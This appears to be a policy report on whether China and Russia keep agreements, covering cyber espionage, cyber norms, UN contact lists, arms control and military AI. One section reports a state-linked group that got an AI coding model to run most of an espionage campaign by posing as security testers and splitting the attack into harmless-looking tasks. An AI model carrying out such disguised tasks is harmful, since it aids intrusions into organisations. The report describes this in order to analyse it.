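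If the Americans understood him correctly, though, the remark made sense. Access to a rival's water supply can't deter the rival until the rival knows about it. American officials may have reasoned the same way in 2016, when the press learned that US hackers were inside Russia's power grid. Because the truth worked as a threat in Geneva, Beijing had a reason to be honest there that it lacked in the APT10 case.

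The meeting did not end the campaign. In December 2023 the FBI had disrupted a network of hijacked home routers that Volt Typhoon used to disguise where its attacks came from. The group had already started on a replacement, according to research that the telecoms company Lumen released on 28 October 2026. Lumen calls the replacement Silent Train. The hackers string together compromised routers and office equipment, use the chain for a few hours and then take it apart. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that they saved the network for their most sensitive work, such as breaking in and taking data out.

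Most of the victims were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with military ties, many of them in Hawaii, California and Texas. US forces in the Indo-Pacific have their headquarters in Hawaii. Lumen's researchers think the choice of targets points to preparation for disruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). They also warned that their findings did not cover all of the group's activity. Defence contractors and universities are natural targets for ordinary spying too, so the target list is not enough to establish what the hackers wanted from each one.

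### Salt Typhoon

A different group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies including Verizon and AT&T. Anne Neuberger, the White House official who had led the ransomware talks with Russia, said the hackers recorded calls by "very senior" American political figures. The group also spent almost a year inside the networks of state National Guards. By September 2025 the FBI was saying the group had hit organisations in more than 80 countries.

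In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group was also thought to have got into email systems used by the staff of several congressional committees. It wasn't clear whether the hackers had read any messages, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. The following month, Norway's security service reported that the group had also been active in Norway.

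The hacking almost certainly did not breach the 2015 pledge, even though the victims include private companies. The hackers were after government secrets and the conversations of telephone companies' customers, and the pledge covers only the theft of trade secrets.

SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China* reports that the two governments also discussed Salt Typhoon in Geneva. Beijing could not have assured the Americans that it was only collecting intelligence without admitting that it was in their networks, and Moscow had the same problem after SolarWinds.

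### The campaign run with an AI model

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious use of its coding tool. Two months later, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations worldwide and broken into a few of them.

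They told the model that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in only for a handful of decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing login details that didn't work.

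Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible but published few technical details that outsiders could use to check the claim. It could see how the hackers used its product, which is better evidence than most companies have. That evidence still doesn't show which Chinese agency, if any, gave the orders.

The pledge might have covered part of this campaign, whose targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Stealing a chemical maker's formulas for a Chinese competitor would plainly breach the pledge if the state was behind the theft, while spying on a government agency would not. The pledge applies whether a person or a model does the hacking, but a model can go through many more targets in the same time, and someone would have to work out the purpose of each theft before calling it a violation.

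### The pledge in 2026

Neither government seems to have formally renounced the pledge, but it has little visible role in their current disputes. American complaints in 2026 have mostly concerned infrastructure and espionage. In October, US and allied agencies accused Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company, of building tools and networks for hackers who break into critical infrastructure. Chris Butera of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said hackers linked to Beijing were getting into such systems "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing" (ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026)).

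Companies like Integrity also make the word "knowingly" in the pledge more of a problem than it was in 2015. The Blaze's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 American prosecutors described a hacking group called QTFY, whose employer allegedly sold its services to customers including the MSS and the PLA. A contractor with several customers can steal for a ministry and also for a company. Officials can then deny knowing about the theft for the company, and sometimes that denial may be true.

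In September 2026, US agencies warned about Chinese AI companies' "distillation" of American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The 2015 pledge would apply only if the Chinese government was conducting or knowingly supporting this, and if copying a model's answers counts as stealing intellectual property, which lawyers could dispute.

Detected hacking fell again in 2026. The security company Trellix counted 41.4 percent less activity by Chinese state hackers over April to September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026). Trump and Xi held summits in May and September, so the timing looks a little like the summer of 2015. Trellix thought geopolitics might be part of the reason, but warned that the hackers might have changed targets or become harder to detect. Silent Train was running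 throughout this period. Trellix's count, like FireEye's, covered all state hacking, not just the theft of trade secrets.

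## International cyber norms and contact lists

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. The norms addressed sabotage, which the 2015 pledge on trade secrets did not cover. Western governments have since blamed Russian military intelligence for several attacks that the norms were supposed to discourage.

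### The norms of 2015

Under the most important norm here, states should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or disrupts the services it provides to the public. Under other norms, states should help a country that asks for assistance during an attack on its infrastructure, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful hacking. Russia and China also got a provision they wanted, under which governments should substantiate their accusations.

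The infrastructure norm covers only hacking that is "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so a government whose lawyers think an operation is legal can say that the norm doesn't apply. Governments disagree about what the law prohibits. France holds that breaking into its networks can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept that international law has a separate rule on sovereignty that hacking could violate. Still, cutting off a foreign city's electricity in peacetime would very clearly violate international law.

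### The power cuts and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, in a resolution that Russia had introduced. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

The hackers had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies, after sending staff emails with infected attachments. On the day of the attack, they took control of the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers one after another. They also wiped machines and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so that customers couldn't report the fault. Engineers had to go to the substations and close the breakers by hand, and they restored power within about six hours. A year later, hackers attacked a substation near Kyiv with malware that could send commands to the equipment by itself, and part of the capital lost power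 for about an hour.

NotPetya was far more destructive. In June 2017, hackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread by itself through company networks, so it reached computers outside Ukraine within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

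In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and both power cuts. None of them has stood trial, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on American intelligence. In 2018 the Slovak security firm ESET found that a tool used by the NotPetya hackers shared much of its code with the malware from the second power cut. This is good evidence that one group was behind both attacks, but it doesn't show who employs the group. Outsiders mostly have to trust the accusing governments on that point.

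Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the NotPetya accusation part of a "Russophobic campaign". Russian companies, including the oil firm Rosneft, had also reported attacks, but this is weak evidence of innocence because malware that escapes from its target can easily hit its makers' own country.

If the attribution is right, the Russian military broke the norm at least three times in 18 months. The norm covers only intentional damage, so Russia might argue that the damage to Maersk doesn't count because it was unintended. That defence doesn't work for the Ukrainian banks, transport and power companies that NotPetya hit on the first day.

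The United States is also open to criticism. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows exploit that the National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of, although another of the 2015 norms encourages states to report flaws like the one it used. The United States and Israel are the main suspects in Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges several years before the norms existed.

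China's record on this norm looks better than Russia's. Chinese hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon have broken into American infrastructure, but they are not known to have shut anything down.

### Viasat and the law of war

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. They got into the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's armed forces and civilians across Europe used the network. In Germany, the operator of 5,800 wind turbines lost its remote connection to them, though they kept generating.

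The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May, and Britain said Russia was almost certainly responsible. Russia denied responsibility. The public technical evidence is thinner than for NotPetya. Researchers at the firm SentinelOne found similarities to older malware that the FBI had linked to Russian state hackers, but they had only medium confidence in the connection.

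The Viasat hack is a weak example of a broken cyber norm, though it often appears on lists of them. The 2015 norm covers only hacking that international law already forbids, so a lawful wartime attack doesn't breach it. In war, a state may attack a military objective, which can include a communications network that the enemy's army relies on. It must not attack purely civilian objects, and the civilian harm it expects must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Russia's invasion was illegal, but the laws of war judge each attack separately. A fair-minded lawyer could conclude that the network was a legitimate target and still question whether the expected disruption to German wind turbines was excessive.

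The same argument seems a weak excuse for the earlier power cuts. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court concluded in 2016 that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, so the laws of war arguably applied. But some customers who lost power in 2015 lived in western Ukraine, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting. Russia also insisted at the time that its forces weren't fighting in eastern Ukraine, so it is hard for it to claim the rights of a country at war there.

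### The argument over a treaty

Russia and China would blame this on relying on voluntary norms. Russia first brought the subject to the UN in 1998, according to PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*. In 2011 Russia and China jointly proposed a code of conduct, and Russia published its own draft convention. Russian delegates were still pressing for legally binding agreements at the UN's July 2026 meeting on cyber security, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association. China submitted a paper at the same meeting calling for updated international rules and respect for "digital sovereignty", including each country's right to choose its own AI technologies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026)).

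Part of the Chinese and Russian case concerns who interprets the rules. A few mostly Western states have the intelligence to trace attacks. They publish accusations but withhold most of the evidence, then impose sanctions, so they both make the accusation and decide guilt. These states have also published many of the first opinions on how existing law applies. The Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN (2020) objected to states presenting such opinions as "ready-made guidelines" for others. A small state with few lawyers might well share this complaint, even if it has no sympathy for Russian cyber operations.

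Western governments reply that the law already exists. The European Union told the July meeting that international law is "fit for purpose", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Pacific island states warned against rushing into new binding rules before countries have the legal expertise to apply the old ones. Many Western officials also suspect that a treaty would protect censorship. The 2011 code would have had states cooperate to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability, which could cover a foreign news site.

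The other reply is that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a cyber weapon is a file that anyone can copy and hide. Spies also use much of the same software to steal documents, and no major power will open its spy agencies to inspection.

This objection is strong against a ban on having cyber weapons or on gaining hidden access to a rival's power grid. It is much weaker against a ban on attacks that cause damage. The power cuts in Ukraine were plain to see, and governments publicly named a culprit for NotPetya within eight months. The objection applies equally to the voluntary norms, which Western governments support, but a treaty, unlike the norms, might lead a government to give something up in the belief that its rival had done the same.

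Russia has also been reluctant to confirm some of the law that already binds it, which raises doubts about whether it sincerely wants binding limits. In 2017, four days before the NotPetya attack, a later UN expert group failed to agree on a report, partly because some members wouldn't endorse text on self-defence and the laws of war. The UN talks that ended in 2025 also left the laws of war out of their final report, an omission that Switzerland regretted in July 2026 on behalf of a group of more than 30 states. Opponents of such language, including Russia and China, have argued that it would legitimise fighting in cyberspace. Supporters answer that the laws of war limit the fighting without approving of it.

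### The lists of contacts

The two camps have found it easier to agree on contact lists. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China, adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Under one of the first 11, each state names a contact for cyber incidents. Russia and Ukraine could therefore use this arrangement before a cyberattack first cut power in Ukraine, but nobody has shown that it made any difference.

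The UN list, called the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, was a Russian initiative. A group of other states proposed a rival list, which the UN's disarmament office would run and would consider operational once 50 states had named contacts (PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*). Dominioni (2026) records in *Confidence-building measures* that the United States and China were both hesitant at first, and that states worried about cost, sovereignty and overlap with existing networks. The directory opened in May 2024 with 92 states. By July 2026 it had 125 of the 193 UN members, by Russia's count.

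Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. The UN office sends them all a test email every six months without announcing the date, and they have 48 hours to confirm that they received it. An official gave the results of the December 2024 test to a UN meeting, which Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) transcribed:

| Response to the test | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Within 48 hours | 179 |
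| Late | 22 |
| None | 67 |
| Total registered | 281 |

(The first three figures add up to only 268, and the official didn't explain the other 13.) Every contact answered in 46 of the 112 states then registered, some answered in another 46, and none answered in the remaining 20, or about 18 percent, even though the email required only a reply. However, the test took place shortly before Christmas, when the directory was only seven months old. The UN office did not name the states that failed because it didn't want to embarrass them, so outsiders can't tell from these figures how Russia or China did.

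Russia has at least described using the directory. In February 2025, its delegate said that its technical contact had found ten inactive contacts and at least four more who lacked the authority to respond to its notifications. By July 2026, according to a second United Nations transcript, Russia was complaining that some governments, especially those that accuse other states of cyberattacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. Putin made the same complaint about Washington in Geneva in 2021. As then, outsiders can't check the claim, because nobody has published the requests.

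A Western agency might also not answer for a less political reason. Russia's technical contact is its National Computer Incident Coordination Center, according to the Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN, and that centre belongs to the FSB. A country that replied with details of a break-in would give them to a Russian security service, which might learn how to avoid detection next time. Australia raised a different worry in July, that requests could overwhelm small countries. Vanuatu said the same few of its officials often have to run all of these channels at once.

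China has been less vocal about using the directory, and there is no public example of China sending or answering a serious request through it. In the UN talks, China argued for treating the disclosure of software flaws as a way to build trust, but since 2021 its rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Western researchers have found that some of this information reaches the MSS, whose hackers could use it.

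### The permanent UN forum

The directory now comes under a permanent UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. Its opening session in March ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the first full meeting, in July, Ukraine used its right of reply to call one of Russia's speeches disinformation. Russia offered to organise cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices and asked for a separate agenda item on the directory. States still hadn't agreed on a standard form for messages between contacts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the working groups for 7–11 December.

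This is unsurprising for a new body that works by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that campaigns on internet policy, warned in April that the consensus rule could slow the body down if states treat it as requiring unanimity. Russia, China or the United States could then block anything it disliked.

### Does joining a list show anything?

Russia is the strongest evidence that joining a contact list is not a sign of restraint. It proposed the UN directory, named its contacts and keeps urging other states to join, yet Western governments blame it for the most damaging attacks on infrastructure.

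This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. The officials who answer the directory's emails don't work for the GRU and may know nothing about its operations. A government can also sincerely want warnings about attacks on its own networks while it attacks another state's. Joining takes almost no effort and commits a state to very little, so a state that plans to sabotage its neighbour has as much reason to join as a peaceful one.

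The lists may still be worth having. Tonga has few diplomats who deal with cyber security, so a list of email contacts in 125 countries could save them hours in an emergency. It would help most with criminal attacks, where the other government has nothing to hide.

Russia has suggested telling states the results of the tests of the UN directory, so that contacts that no longer work can be removed. Publishing the results by country would be better, since it would at least show which states respond to messages. But a request to stop an attack coming from the recipient's own territory, sent while there was still time to limit the damage, would be a more meaningful test. Nobody has yet published an example of Russia or China answering such a request through the directory.

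## Competing explanations of the record

Russia proposed the UN's cyber contact list while, if Western governments are right, its military intelligence service was attacking other countries' infrastructure. Many officials in Washington would call this cynical. Others would say that Russia acted as most powerful states do, that the officials on the list have no say over the hackers, or that the Americans behaved the same way first. These four explanations could also apply to the whole Chinese and Russian record, and each leads to different expectations about the next agreement.

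### Agreements as tools of competition

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, reviewed 35 years of American compliance reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). He concluded that Moscow disregards some of its obligations when it sees Washington as an adversary, "that is, when effective arms control is most necessary". By his account, Moscow's compliance improved as the Cold War ended, then worsened again from the mid-2000s.

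His list includes several less famous cases. In 2007 Russia "suspended" a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, although the treaty did not allow suspension. Russia also avoided announcing exercises of up to 100,000 troops by claiming they were surprise drills. In 1991 and 1992 Moscow promised to eliminate nuclear warheads for its short-range ground forces, but the United States believes it did not fully keep that promise.

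DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, is blunter about those warheads, saying there was "one side that earnestly abided by its commitments" and one that disregarded them. He also says that China used the years of US-Russian restraint to expand its own arsenal. A treaty can help a rival that never signed it, but China broke no promise by expanding, since New START did not bind it.

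The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* describes two ways in which a treaty can hurt those who keep it. A rival can leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits, or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. This argument is strongest where nobody can check compliance. A government facing a free press and an independent legislature will struggle to hide a weapons programme for 20 years, so an unverifiable treaty restrains such a government more than it restrains a closed state.

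Ford's own evidence doesn't support the sweeping version of this view. He calls strategic nuclear arms control a success story because Russia consistently complied with START, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and, up to the time he wrote, New START. He also writes that Washington told Moscow it would sign no further strategic arms treaty until the Soviets dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, so it evidently responded to the threat of losing a treaty it wanted.

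American officials are not neutral judges either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argues that the State Department offered little evidence for its charges while the administration was dismantling its own arms control commitments.

### Ordinary self-interest

On the second view, China and Russia, like most states, keep agreements that serve them and that others can check. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, attributes the Cold War arms reductions to pragmatism. Each superpower accepted limits because the other did too, and both were safer as a result.

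Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, makes a similar case about China. He argues that Beijing won't accept a limit on nuclear weapons alone because it fears that American missile defences and conventional weapons could leave it unable to retaliate. He proposed a single ceiling covering launchers for land-based missiles with ranges above 500 km, launchers for submarine-based ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. At the time the two countries had similar totals, so neither would have had to concede a lead. Nobody has tried the proposal. China has since built three large fields of missile silos, so the totals may no longer match.

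Zhao also reports that many Chinese experts doubt whether inspections would catch cheating by the more technologically advanced side, by which they mean the United States. They also worry that inspectors would spy.

China accepts inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by the State Council Information Office, counts 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and puts the total above that of any other member state. The count doesn't cover what the inspectors found, but it shows that Beijing will open sites to foreigners when it sees little to lose.

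There is a logical problem with separating these first two views. "They break agreements when it pays" and "they keep agreements when it pays" describe nearly the same behaviour. One more term in the earlier inequality shows where they differ. Suppose that a government breaks an agreement when

G > p × R + C

where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection, R is the total cost of retaliation, and C is what the government feels it loses by breaking its word even if nobody ever finds out. Lawyers might object, for example, or officials might refuse to take part. People who see treaties as tools of competition think that C is close to zero in Moscow and Beijing but substantial in Washington. People who see ordinary self-interest think it is similar everywhere.

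Both views predict compliance when a breach is easy to see, because p × R is large and C hardly matters. When a breach is almost impossible to detect, only C restrains the government, so hidden breaches are the best evidence for choosing between the two views.

### Weak control over the services

A leader can make a promise sincerely and still fail to make his armed forces or spies keep it. A commonly cited example is the first flight test of China's J-20 stealth fighter, on 11 January 2011. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing to improve military ties, and the jet flew hours before he met President Hu Jintao, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China flight-tests stealth jet during Gates' visit* (2011). Pentagon officials said Hu seemed not to know about the test.

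Gates later spoke of a worrying "disconnect" between China's civilian and military leaders. He grouped the flight with China's 2007 anti-satellite missile test and the 2009 confrontation with the Impeccable. But he also said he had "no doubt" that Hu and the civilian leadership had ultimate authority over the military (the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader’s control over military* (2011)).

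Hu Jintao may well have known about the J-20 test flight that took place during Robert Gates's visit. He told Gates that the test was planned in advance and had nothing to do with the visit, according to The Washington Times (2011). Sinocism's *Hu Knew About The J-20 Test Flight?* reports political scientist Victor Shih's suggestion that Hu approved the flight and left the timing to the PLA. RANE's *A Chinese Flight Test and U.S. Demands* (2011) finds it hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence, and even harder to believe that Hu was surprised. The flight broke no agreement, and at most it shows that the PLA kept China's leaders badly informed.

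Xi Jinping has asserted control much more forcefully than Hu did. In September 2026 the party expelled Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer after Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), they had formed "self-serving cliques", been dishonest with the party and taken bribes for promotions. The Central Military Commission is down from seven members to two, as Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports. The remaining two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who made his name investigating other officers. In October the party put Zhang Shengmin on the Politburo, which had been without a military member since the purges, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

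The purges can support either side. A leader who can sack nearly his whole high command is plainly in charge of it, but by the party's own account some of these generals had been deceiving him. The charges may also be cover for a political quarrel. Turnover is the more practical problem for anyone who wants to reach the PLA in a crisis. Liu held the post from which Li Zuocheng took General Milley's calls. The party has also expelled both ministers who rebuffed Lloyd Austin in 2023. Their refusals matched Beijing's public position, so there is no sign that either was acting alone.

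Chinese hacking contractors are better evidence of weak control. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged employees of the contractor i-Soon and alleged that the company sometimes hacked on official orders and sometimes on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry. It allegedly asked between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. Under such an arrangement, the state can pay for a theft that no senior official ordered.

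Russia's intelligence services compete with each other too, but rival services can duplicate each other's work while carrying out the same leader's policy. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found two Russian groups inside the Democratic National Committee's network. It linked them to different services, saw no sign that they were working together, and found that they had separately stolen some of the same passwords. But American intelligence agencies concluded that Putin had ordered the wider campaign to influence the election.

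The Wagner Group escaped Putin's control for a day in June 2023, when its fighters marched towards Moscow. Afterwards he said the state had paid the group more than 86 billion roubles in a year. His statement makes it harder to treat Wagner as a private company whose actions abroad were not the Kremlin's responsibility.

### Washington as the unreliable party

Beijing says it is the United States that cannot keep an agreement. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of weakening arms control by pulling out of treaties. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* confirms that this means the United States. When DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test, Chinese ambassador Shen Jian replied that Washington was "the culprit for the aggravation of the arms race", according to Japan Today.

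The complaint usually starts with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles launched by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia. In 2018 he unveiled a new generation of nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to the withdrawal.

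The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 because of Russia's 9M729 missile. DiNanno says that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage" and that American missiles with the formerly banned ranges are now close to deployment. President Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, which would have been a reason to leave even if Russia had complied.

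The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Ford says Russian obstruction led directly to the American withdrawal in 2020. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in September 2019 it refused to allow a flight over a military exercise. These were breaches, though by Ford's account the two sides had resolved some of the earlier disputes. Several European allies regretted the American decision. They have fewer satellites than the United States and so had more use for the flights.

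The strongest example in support of Beijing's view is probably the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which included China and Russia. The United States left it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, but both were already true when Obama agreed to it.

When he let New START lapse, Trump also said it was "being grossly violated" (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). That is fair if he meant Russia's refusal of inspections, but if he meant the limits on weapons, it goes well beyond the State Department's finding that Russia may have exceeded one of them by a small number.

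The United States announced that it was leaving the three arms treaties and used their exit clauses. This is less dangerous than cheating, because the other side knows that the limit no longer applies and can prepare. But it gives Moscow and Beijing a good reason to doubt that the United States will stay in an agreement after its next election.

Two other complaints concern secret conduct. Stuxnet was malware that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that it was a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has acknowledged it, so there is no official justification. It was probably meant to slow a programme that the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend. Stuxnet broke no cyber agreement, because none existed,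 but it makes American objections to attacks on infrastructure harder to take seriously.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, began to reveal the extent of American electronic spying. Press reports based on his documents said the agency had broken into the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. Washington defended itself by distinguishing commercial spying from other spying, a distinction it later wrote into the 2015 pledge. The press reports did not show it passing stolen trade secrets to American firms. But the distinction suits a country whose companies often already have the best technology.

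### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what one should expect to see if each explanation is right.

| Explanation | Breach easy to see | Breach hidden | Relations turn bad | A new service takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of competition | Mostly kept | Broken for almost any gain | More cheating | No change |
| Ordinary self-interest | Kept | Broken only for a large gain | Open suspension of whatever helps the rival | No change |
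| Weak control | Sometimes broken for little gain | Broken without leaders knowing, then stopped on exposure | Little change | Conduct changes without a new policy |
| Washington unreliable | Kept while Washington keeps its side | Kept on the same condition | Breaches follow an American breach or exit | No change |

The last explanation is the easiest to test because it depends on the order of events. The weak-control explanation depends on what leaders do once they can no longer claim ignorance.

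### Russia

| Case | What happened | Explanation it supports | Explanation it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Secret breach from the start | Competition | Washington unreliable |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Visible breach for a modest saving | Weak control | Self-interest |
| 9M729 missile | Secret breach for a valuable weapon | Competition or self-interest | Weak control |
| New START limits | Largely kept, then openly suspended | Self-interest | Competition |
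| Chemical weapons | Declared stocks destroyed, nerve agent used in 2018 | Competition | Weak control |

Ford's claim that Moscow cheats more when relations are bad doesn't fit its largest breach, the secret biological weapons program Biopreparat. The Soviet Union built Biopreparat during the détente of the early 1970s, while it was signing SALT, and kept it running through Gorbachev's thaw. By American estimates, Russia also began developing the 9M729, the missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty, in the mid-2000s, before relations reached their worst. Russia's open suspensions, including those of the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023, fit periods of bad relations much better. Good relations are therefore weak evidence that Moscow isn't cheating in secret.

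Chemical weapons allow a particularly clear comparison between inspected and hidden activity under a single treaty. In 2017, under international inspection, Russia finished destroying the nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018, a Russian nerve agent almost killed the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and a British woman later died from it. The US State Department concluded that Russia had kept an undeclared programme. Weak central control is a poor explanation for the attack, because a British public inquiry found in 2025 that Putin must have authorised it. Russia denies involvement.

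Weak control also fails to explain why the pilots who brought down an American drone in 2023 were nominated for awards. It is a better explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar, and for the military biological laboratories that stayed closed to outsiders after Yeltsin admitted to the weapons programme. Even at Krasnoyarsk, though, it accounts for the start of construction better than for Moscow's six-year defence of the radar.

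The Russian complaint about Washington has some merit in the INF case, since Russia first tested the 9M729 six years after the United States left the missile defence treaty. It has no merit on biological weapons, because the United States had already renounced its own, although Alibek's colleagues believed it had not.

Ordinary self-interest therefore explains Russia's visible conduct well. Where nobody could check, Moscow broke its commitments on biological, chemical and intermediate-range weapons, which suggests that C is low there. But we learn only of hidden breaches that eventually come out, and if Moscow passed up a chance to cheat in secret, we would see no trace of it. American restraint on biological weapons is also a weak comparison, because Nixon's advisers saw little use for them. Iraq and South Africa ran secret biological weapons programmes too, so such cheating isn't peculiar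 to Russia, though most states have never been caught doing anything similar.

### China

| Case | What happened | Explanation it supports | Explanation it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections | Accepted, in large numbers | Self-interest | Competition |
| M-11 missiles, 1992 | Shipped after the US sold fighters to Taiwan | Washington unreliable | None clearly |
| Later missile exports | Whole missiles rare, parts continued | Self-interest | Washington unreliable |
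| 2015 cyber pledge | Detected hacking fell first, theft returned by 2018 | Competition or weak control | Washington unreliable |
| Military talks, 2022 | Cancelled over Taiwan | Self-interest | Weak control |

The cyber pledge is the only Chinese case in which a different service took over. Hacking shifted from the PLA to the MSS, and clumsy break-ins gave way to stealthier ones. Weak control predicts such a change, which also fits the idea that Xi learned from American indictments what his own people were doing. But Beijing could no longer plead ignorance after December 2018, when Washington publicly tied named hackers to the MSS. It denied everything, and if American prosecutors are right, contractors went on selling stolen data to the MSS for several more years. By then the leadership was at least tolerating the trade.

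China's complaint about American withdrawals is weaker than Russia's because China never belonged to the missile defence, INF or Open Skies treaties. The United States broke no promise to China by leaving them, though China could still draw conclusions about American promises in general. The M-11 case fits the complaint better, since China had a specific grievance and the shipment followed it. The cyber pledge doesn't fit, because some MSS campaigns began before the pledge and continued while the United States was keeping its side.

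The main evidence that China cheats deliberately is its commercial hacking and the alleged nuclear test of 2020. The hacking was real, but the United States gave up nothing for the pledge and breaches were hard to prove, so ordinary self-interest would lead to the same result. The test remains unproven. Overall, self-interest best explains the Chinese cases, with weak control accounting for some of the hacking, but the evidence is thinner than for Russia because China has made few promises that would hurt its interests if kept.

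Xi's purges allow another test because they have put new commanders in charge. If close passes at sea and in the air become noticeably rarer or more common without a change in Beijing's policy, the officers in charge affect China's conduct more than most analysts think.

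## Chinese and Russian conduct on military AI so far

Self-interest explains most of how China and Russia have treated older agreements, and it fits their conduct on military AI too. China supports human control in general terms but abstains on proposals to negotiate rules for particular weapons. Russia votes against these proposals and already uses partly autonomous drones in Ukraine. Since 2025 the United States has also voted against them. American and Chinese presidents reached understandings on human control in 2024 and 2026, but there is no public sign that either understanding changed a weapons programme.

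### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Chinese diplomats wrote, presumably with the United States in mind, that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

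China returned to these themes in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024) describes the initiative as a response to a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States issued in February 2023. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 takes much the same position.

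China was more specific in 2018, when it told the CCW that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It described these as weapons that work without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn by themselves beyond what their makers expected. In 2022 China used a similar list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

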